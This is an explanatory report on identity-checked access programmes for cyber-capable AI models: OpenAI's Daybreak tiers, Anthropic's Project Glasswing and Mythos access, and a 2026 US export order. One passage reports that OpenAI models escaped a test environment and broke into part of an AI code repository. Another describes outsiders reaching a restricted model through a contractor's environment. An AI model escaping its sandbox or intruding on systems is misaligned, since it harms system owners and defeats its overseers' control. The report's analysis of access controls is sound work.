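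## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI vets people and organisations that defend computer systems, and its models then refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI also uses identity checks to keep people out, which was the main purpose of the checks at Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

OpenAI had started with a simpler check for its API customers. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, which gave organisations access to its most advanced models if they showed a government-issued ID. According to Singh in Business Standard, OpenAI wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations might not qualify. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets a stricter limit of one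 account or organisation per person and doesn't mention 90 days.

The cyber programme began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

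In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its suite of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that this came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable specialised model, at first for a limited number of Red customers.

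### Why knowing the user can reduce refusals

A request for help with security often looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might send before repairing her software or an attacker might send about code he plans to attack. A provider that sees only the request has to refuse both or help both. OpenAI argues that it can refuse less often if it also knows who is asking.

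OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by level of access. A user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Defenders write such code to confirm that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the code. When the user then asks for a test on a live server, GPT-5.5 with trusted access also declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the test.

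The printed request did not show who owned the server. OpenAI had checked the user, but a verified professional can still use a tool on a system she has no right to test. OpenAI addresses this risk with rules, legal attestations and monitoring. In the same announcement, OpenAI said wider access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission.

### What each tier unlocks

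OpenAI has two layers of safeguards. Separate programs screen requests and can block them, and OpenAI also trains the model to decline some. OpenAI can turn off the screening for an approved account, but it cannot turn off the trained refusals in the same way, so it trains separate Cyber models that decline fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared the access levels using an internal test of advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Nearly all the extra help with these techniques therefore comes with Red access. The test did not cover routine work such as reviewing code, so it is a poor guide to Blue's value for that work.

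Members of Red do not always get a more capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse than Sol in another test that also graded the written report, partly because its reports sometimes lacked detail.

By late 2026, OpenAI's overview of the programme listed these levels of access:

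| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Red organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
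| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Ordinary customers can therefore use Astra, but not for the riskier security work. The exception in the table applies to someone who has Blue access inside an organisation approved for Red. Astra refuses fewer of her requests when she works within that organisation, but standard safeguards apply if she uses her own Blue account at home. OpenAI ties this permission to her employer as well as to her.

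### Checking the applicant

The first of the four links, identity proofing, depends largely on Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan.

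For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona emails the organisation's contact to check the business. OpenAI then does its own check of whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and decides between Blue and Red. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

In April OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria to avoid arbitrarily deciding who may defend themselves. A passport check comes close to that standard, but OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which require judgement. A bank with a large security department can make that case more easily than a hobbyist who maintains a small open-source library, even if thousands of companies depend on the library.

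### Protecting the login

An account becomes more valuable to steal once OpenAI has approved its owner. George Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* quotes an email in which OpenAI warned members of this. To strengthen authentication, the second link, OpenAI requires individual members to use passkeys.

A passkey is a private cryptographic key that replaces a password. When the user logs in, the website sends a fresh random number, and her device signs it together with the website's address. If a fake login page passes the number on, the signature covers the fake page's address, so the real website rejects it. Some passkeys are stored in software and can sync between devices, so a thief who takes over the owner's cloud account may get them. A hardware-backed passkey never leaves a small physical device. When the user registers the device,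 OpenAI checks its attestation to confirm that the device is an accepted model.

Reports give different dates for the passkey rule because OpenAI tightened it in stages:

- **From 1 June 2026**, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) still allowed software passkeys.
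- **From 1 September**, OpenAI's August announcement required a hardware key for every individual account in the programme, including Blue.
- **By 1 October**, existing individual members had to comply or lose their trusted access, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. OpenAI apparently gave them an extra month.

Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system, which gives staff one login for all their work software, resisted phishing. OpenAI now requires single sign-on wherever an organisation uses Red.

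A hardware key also makes lending an account less convenient, because a member who mails her only key to a friend can't log in with it herself. But she can register a spare and lend that, or log in and let the friend use her computer. Malware on her laptop could also take over a session after she has logged in. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, which gives an attacker less time.

### Tying each request to an approved project

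Binding individual requests, the third link, is harder because a hardware key does not sign what a program sends to the API. OpenAI instead limits reduced refusals to particular projects within a customer's account:

1. An owner of the approved organisation turns on Blue or Red for a named project. Both are off at first, and the default project cannot have either.
2. The security team takes an API key from that project.
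3. Its software sends the key with each request, along with a setting that names the tier.
4. If the project, the model and the tier match the approval, OpenAI applies the looser safeguards.

A key that leaks from the same company's customer-service chatbot therefore doesn't unlock the security functions. But the security team's key is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can specify the tier as the team does. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed, so a thief with the key would have to work from inside the customer's network. The onboarding guide sets no such default for the other models.

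### Keeping access inside the organisation

The fourth link is control over what the holder does for others. OpenAI forbids members to resell or relay their access or to build it into products for customers. An administrator can give Daybreak to selected employees and keep it off for everyone else. These settings prevent a careless employee from turning on Daybreak for a public chatbot. They do little to stop a member from copying a stranger's question into his own approved account, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring.

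Monitoring is harder for customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI does not store their requests. In April OpenAI warned that its permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where it might know less about the user and the purpose. But four months later it offered both tiers through Amazon's Bedrock service, where customers still need OpenAI's approval (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

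For GPT-6 Cyber, API projects with zero data retention generally must also use a feature called Private Safety Processing. Defenders have good reason to want their requests deleted, because their prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in, for example, a hospital's network, and any stored copy could leak.

### What a check can achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

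| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

As with the detector for fraudulent Claude accounts, most of the people the check turns away are legitimate, about 55 for every malicious person it stops. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were malicious, the check would turn away between five and six legitimate people for every malicious one.

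The check also makes the admitted group safer. If s is the share of malicious applicants it stops and f the share of legitimate ones it refuses, the odds that a user is malicious change by a factor of

(1 − s)/(1 − f).

Here that ratio is 0.1/0.95, so the odds fall from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 9,490. By a simple estimate, OpenAI could then answer requests whose misuse would do 9.5 times as much damage without raising the expected harm per user. If the check stopped only half of the malicious applicants, that multiple would be 1.9. This gives OpenAI a reason to ask for more evidence before it grants Red.

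The calculation assumes that malicious and legitimate members are equally likely to make a given request. Attackers probably ask for attack tools more often, which reduces the benefit. The programme may also draw in attackers, because it offers help they cannot get from an ordinary account.

If everyone who fails tries once more, with the same chances as before, the number of malicious people admitted rises from 10 to 19, while the number of legitimate people refused falls from 4,995 to about 250. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the failures come from blurry photos. A second attempt doesn't help a person whose country's documents OpenAI doesn't accept, because she fails every time. OpenAI offers another attempt to only some applicants.

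Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's real check does better or worse than this, because the company's four main announcements between February and August 2026 don't give the number of applicants, refusals or members caught misusing their access. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) still gave the membership only as "thousands". If OpenAI published the number of refusals and the share it later reversed, outsiders could at least begin to estimate how many legitimate applicants it turns away.

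Applicants OpenAI rejects keep their ordinary access, so a wrongful rejection is much less serious than a ban, provided the ordinary model remains useful. Liu joined the programme because OpenAI's models had been blocking his security work, and Axios reported that frontier models refused defenders' requests at high rates. If a provider restricts its default model further because professionals can apply for an exemption, those it wrongly rejects end up with less access than they had before.

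### When a verified account does harm

Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than the ten impostors in the example. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the legitimate accounts in a year, they would gain 95 verified accounts. At that scale, a hardware key may prevent more misuse than a stricter passport check. Hijackers would outnumber impostors at any rate above about one in 9,500.

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that hardware keys disrupt criminals who create, test and resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells these keys, but its argument is sound for accounts that thieves take over by phishing. The argument is weaker for accounts that criminals create, because someone paid to pass the ID check can also buy a hardware key and hand it over with the account.

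A genuine professional can also turn against an employer or client. She would have passed every check honestly, since a passport doesn't show what she plans to do. OpenAI's knowledge of her name is a serious deterrent if she has a career and a home address in a country where the police will act, but a weaker one if they can't reach her.

OpenAI accepts that a model with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and identity checks help only with misuse. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped a test environment in the summer and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code, which did not require any outside customer to lie about their identity. In August OpenAI urged Daybreak customers to have a separate automatic review of risky actions before their agents carry them out. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within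 the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Attackers can avoid the programme by using a model whose weights are public. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

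The complaint is strongest where open models can already do the job, because a refusal there delays the defender but barely slows the attacker. Where OpenAI's model is well ahead, approved defenders get a head start until someone publishes comparable weights. After that, OpenAI would have good reason to move the older abilities from Red to Blue, or to drop the check for them. It has said it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

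### What legitimate users pay

Applicants first need an original, physical government photo ID from a country or territory on OpenAI's list. OpenAI rejects expired cards, scans and digital driving licences. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so defenders there cannot join, however good their record.

Applicants may get little explanation when a check fails. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. One customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, that the vendor had accepted his ID but OpenAI still refused him access to its advanced models, without giving a reason or a second attempt. Another, in *Unable to reset the verification link*, had been stuck for more than a month and was unexpectedly paying to use a personal account for work. His employer's requests were therefore running under the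 wrong identity, which the check is meant to prevent. Both complaints concern the check on API organisations, and two posts are too few to show how common such problems are.

The online check may be quick, but applicants then wait for OpenAI's review, and the troubleshooting page gives no time limit for it. A technical fault in the verification process also led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue members. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

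Members have to buy the hardware key and look after it. A member who loses every way of signing in needs a recovery key and must wait 48 hours. If she has also lost her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot restore her access. This restriction is meant to stop impostors from persuading staff to reset a login.

Small teams find it hardest to get access to the most permissive models. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, so an independent researcher who studies advanced attacks generally needs to apply through a business. The business must then run single sign-on and, for GPT-6 Cyber, keep its list of network addresses up to date. At a two-person firm, one of the researchers would have to do this work, which a bank already has staff to handle.

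The ban on serving outsiders also affects consultancies. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if the owner has explicitly agreed, but its onboarding guide excludes security services offered to outside customers. A firm that tests other companies' networks would have to work out which rule applies to each contract. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme.

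### Where the ID goes

Identity proofing creates a new collection of sensitive documents. Leaked identity details are harder to replace than a leaked password, because a new passport takes weeks and a face or date of birth stays the same. The chat service Discord said that a 2025 break-in at a customer-service contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. An appeals process protects people from wrongful refusals, but it can also spread their documents to more staff and computers.

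A leak could be worse for security researchers than for most users, because criminals could pick targets from a file that links names, faces and employers to accounts with unusual hacking permissions. With the anonymous credentials that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed, a member could prove she had passed a check without showing OpenAI her passport, though whoever issued the credential would still have to see it.

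Anthropic introduced ID checks for some users of Claude in April 2026, also through Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must show a physical government ID and sometimes take a live selfie, which usually takes under five minutes. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic's staff review appeals on Persona's system, which avoids creating extra copies. Users who fail several attempts can contact Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called this a first for a major AI chatbot and warned that it could hurt a company with a reputation for privacy. OpenAI was already asking some API customers and security researchers for ID, but those people were applying for extra access. Anthropic may ask for ID when someone wants a particular capability, or as part of a routine check on an existing account. Passing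 the check did not give individuals access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable security model of that spring, which was available to organisations that Anthropic chose through Project Glasswing.

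## Claude Mythos Preview and access granted to organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Over a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models before long, so it set up a programme called Project Glasswing to let the makers of important software repair their flaws first.

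OpenAI's programme for defenders was open to individuals. Anthropic instead approved organisations, which then gave the model to their own people.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic asked the partners to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125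 per million output tokens.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not specify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

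### The group that got in on launch day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They reached it through a third-party vendor's environment, with help from a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

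Anthropic said it was investigating. It had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) that it was unclear which vendor was involved.

The group described its motive as curiosity, and Bloomberg's source said it had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE wrote that the group had reportedly held back to avoid detection. A demonstration can prove that someone has access without showing what else they have asked the model to do. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) added that good intentions are a poor safeguard when a model can write working attacks.

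Two days after Bloomberg's report, the group reportedly still had access. In late April VKTR wrote that the investigation was continuing and that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off.

### How many people one approved name can cover

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought the incident was "bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies had access, and said that each addition to the list made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

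His estimate is easy to reproduce. Suppose Anthropic approves one bank. The figures below are illustrative.

| People at or behind the bank who can use the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Security staff | 40 |
| Testers from two outside firms | 30 |
| Developers who check and repair the flaws | 25 |
| Administrators who manage accounts and servers | 15 |
| Total | 110 |

If every member had 110 users, as this bank does, the first 50 organisations would include 5,500 people, and 200 organisations would include 22,000. Staff turnover would add more. If a fifth of the bank's users left and were replaced within a year, 132 people would have had access at some point, and the bank would have to close 22 accounts.

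The leak formula from the LLaMA case applies here. If each person has a 0.01% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the yearly chance of at least one breach is 42% for 5,500 people and 89% for 22,000. A provider that counted 50 organisations as 50 holders would calculate a chance of 0.5%. At a tenth of that rate per person, the chance for 22,000 people is about 20%. A breach is therefore not inevitable, but preventing one requires very reliable staff controls at every member, and Anthropic does not run those controls.

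The formula does not explain why a breach happened on launch day. With 5,500 people, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a breach in a year, the chance on any particular day is only about 0.15%. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck suggested one reason for the timing, telling SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had amounted to a challenge. The forum's members looked for unreleased models as a hobby, and Anthropic had just announced a very desirable one.

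A shorter list of partners might not have helped either, because the group gained access through a company that worked for Anthropic, whereas Lindner was talking about the companies that Anthropic had approved as users. Laboratories often hire outside firms to test their models, and those firms' employees need access before almost anyone else. They have to be counted as holders even though they aren't on any list of partners.

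Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". This fairly describes an approval that names a company and relies on it to supervise its staff and contractors. It is less accurate for hosting as a whole, because keeping the weights on the provider's machines is a technical control, and nobody reported that it failed.

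### What Anthropic could still take back

Nobody reported that the group had a copy of the Mythos weights, although the word "leaked" in some headlines suggests that it took the model. The group depended on a connection that Anthropic or its vendor could close, whereas anyone who downloaded LLaMA could keep it for good.

The damage from breaches of a hosted model therefore depends on how many outsiders get in and how long they stay. In the example above, giving 22,000 people access would lead to an average of 2.2 breaches a year. If each lasted 14 days, the time between the launch and Bloomberg's report, outsiders would have about 31 days of use a year. Finding each breach within one day would cut this to 2.2 days. Anthropic would have to cut the access list to about 1,570 people to get the same result.

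Intruders who make no hacking requests are hard to detect quickly, because a filter for such requests will miss them. The provider would have to notice that their requests did not fit the contractor's job, which requires knowing what each person with access is supposed to be doing.

As with the resold Claude accounts, outsiders keep the answers they already have. An answer from Mythos could describe an unknown flaw in widely used software, which anyone with the answer could exploit until the developer released a patch. In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch.

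### Rules for people as well as organisations

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. The merged programme covers Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, and has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
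|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Also authorised simulated attacks | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Controls the organisation must confirm | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company accounts and devices | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
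| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In the two higher tiers, a member can add only people from the team named in its application. If the number of people in Anthropic's developer console, including administrators, exceeds the limit, all the member's workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. An outside testing firm is expected to apply in its own name, so the bank's approval would no longer cover the 30 contractors in the bank example.

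Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. If 200 organisations each had the maximum of 25 users, 5,000 people would have access instead of 22,000. The yearly chance of a breach in the example would then fall from 89% to 39%. Background checks and company devices might also lower the chance of a breach per person.

Anthropic has also begun to remove the problem of copied keys, which Microsoft faced with Azure. The higher tiers require customers to turn off API keys in the console, and Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends short-lived workload credentials instead.

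Organisations still vouch for many of these controls themselves, so one with careless managers could confirm background checks that nobody carried out properly. The rules apply to customers, so they would not have covered the vendor in April, which was working for Anthropic.

### What a short list achieves

Vetting 50 organisations is much faster than vetting several thousand employees. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it. An organisation also has a contract, assets and a reputation to protect, and it can find out which employee sent a suspicious request even if Anthropic cannot.

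Organisations and people without access to Mythos Preview can also benefit from it. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anyone who updates Firefox gets those fixes.

By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high in severity, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported that the partners' data came from only 33 organisations. There are about 200 members, so the partners' total would be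 five or six times higher if the others found as many flaws on average, but those 33 may have been the heaviest users.

Punto Informatico also reported that just over 9,300 patches had been released so far, about 7% of the number of flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher. Even so, the partners were finding flaws much faster than anyone was fixing them, and each unrepaired flaw is a risk if attackers get a similar model.

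### Who was left off

All eleven partners named at the launch were American. SiliconANGLE reported that the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also had access and that the Treasury wanted it. At least one foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the model. But a European bank or ministry worried about its own systems had no public procedure for joining Glasswing.

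*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what those who are refused can do about it. It describes a feeling in Europe of being "left out" and dependent on American companies that are themselves exposed to Washington's politics. RUSI published it soon after a US order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for all customers, so the complaint concerns the US government as well as Anthropic.

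RUSI saw the June expansion of Glasswing partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, quoting TechCrunch and the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain and four other European countries among the countries with new members. The expansion addressed much of the complaint about geography. On recourse, Anthropic now publishes the evidence it wants from Red Team applicants and lets those it rejects reapply after seven days, but it still makes the decision. At the launch it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

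Small defenders far outnumbered the organisations with access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, a list of 200 covers 0.1%. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but no Glasswing partner is likely to examine the hospital's booking system, written by a local contractor.

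In August Anthropic offered such organisations the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They could not give the model other instructions, such as to write an attack. This is close to Shevlane's idea of letting people use a tool without handing it over, and it requires less trust in each user. The arrangement suits the hospital if it can pay for an Enterprise plan, but not a researcher who needs to investigate something the product's designers did not foresee.

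Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and their code runs inside products all over the world. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch and used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Access to the model would have been useful to them mainly if it also helped with the repairs. Anthropic later added $35 million in credits for open-source security, largely to support patching.

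Maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but it still blocks most attack work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted multi-stage cyber operations. It succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and 34 of 50 under Red Team Access. A maintainer who wants to confirm a flaw may not need more than Defense Access, but an independent researcher who specialises in simulated attacks cannot apply for Red Team Access.

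Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which is another obstacle for foreign operators of critical systems. A European company that wants to test its own power grid with the fewest restrictions therefore has to describe its plans to Anthropic and accept the US government's involvement in the review.

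## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees.

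Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days without the models.

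In the earlier cases, the provider decided what it needed to know about users and collected it at sign-up. In this case, the government chose the criterion, nationality, and Anthropic did not have that information for most Fable 5 users.

### A private letter to one company

The government did not publish the order. Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

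Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. In such a letter, BIS tells a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

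The letter cited two powers. One lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

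The first power concerns a few hostile countries, but the letter also barred British and Japanese nationals. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence but did not explain how the models would help. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, went further and said he gave no basis for the restrictions.

The part of the order that covers foreigners inside the United States rests on the deemed-export doctrine. Under this doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If the licensing rules cover sending a chip design to India, a company in Texas also needs a licence to show the design to an Indian engineer who works in its office on a work visa. Citizens and lawful permanent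 residents don't count as foreign, so the company doesn't need a licence to show it to an Indian engineer with a green card.

### Whether an answer from a model is an export

Lawyers doubted that this doctrine covers people who use a model over the internet. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends prompts and receives answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

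Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. Congress seems to have seen a gap as well. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had the power.

The weights are an easier case, since they are the technology itself. But they never left Anthropic's control, so a rule about weights would have affected only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein observes that those employees may include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Commerce also had no list entry for weights, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration rule that had created one.

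Commerce had two arguments available for a wider reading, the first of which was distillation. If a model's answers can carry over part of its ability, as Anthropic itself had complained, selling them comes close to handing over the technology. In response, Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. Programs run as object code, which an expert can laboriously turn back into something like the original source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of extraction should count for a model when it doesn't count for a program. Distillation may well be more practical than reverse-engineering object code, but that is a reason to change the rule, and it has little bearing on a person who asks one question.

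The second, narrower argument was that an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This could justify blocking such answers. But Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

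Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to strike the order down, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had settled the matter.

### What compliance would have needed

Anthropic could tell roughly where a request came from and already refused customers in some countries, but location is a poor guide to nationality. A request from Boston may come from a German student, and one from Berlin may come from an American on holiday. According to Reuters, the letter also covered exports to every destination, so on Commerce's reading the American might have needed a licence too.

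A passport would not always have been enough to prove that someone was outside the ban. The ban did not cover a French citizen living permanently in the United States, for example, but her passport showed only her citizenship, so she would have needed a second document.

These difficulties concern people with their own Claude accounts, whom Anthropic can at least contact. Many others use Claude through another company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that indirect use of the model by a foreign employee or contractor, through an internal tool or an automated system, could count as a deemed export.

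| How a person reaches Fable 5 | Who deals with that person | What compliance would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Own Claude account | Anthropic | Proof of citizenship or permanent residence |
| Employer's account | The employer | The status of every employee and contractor with a login, kept up to date |
| Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | The cloud company's customer | The same information, passed on through two companies |
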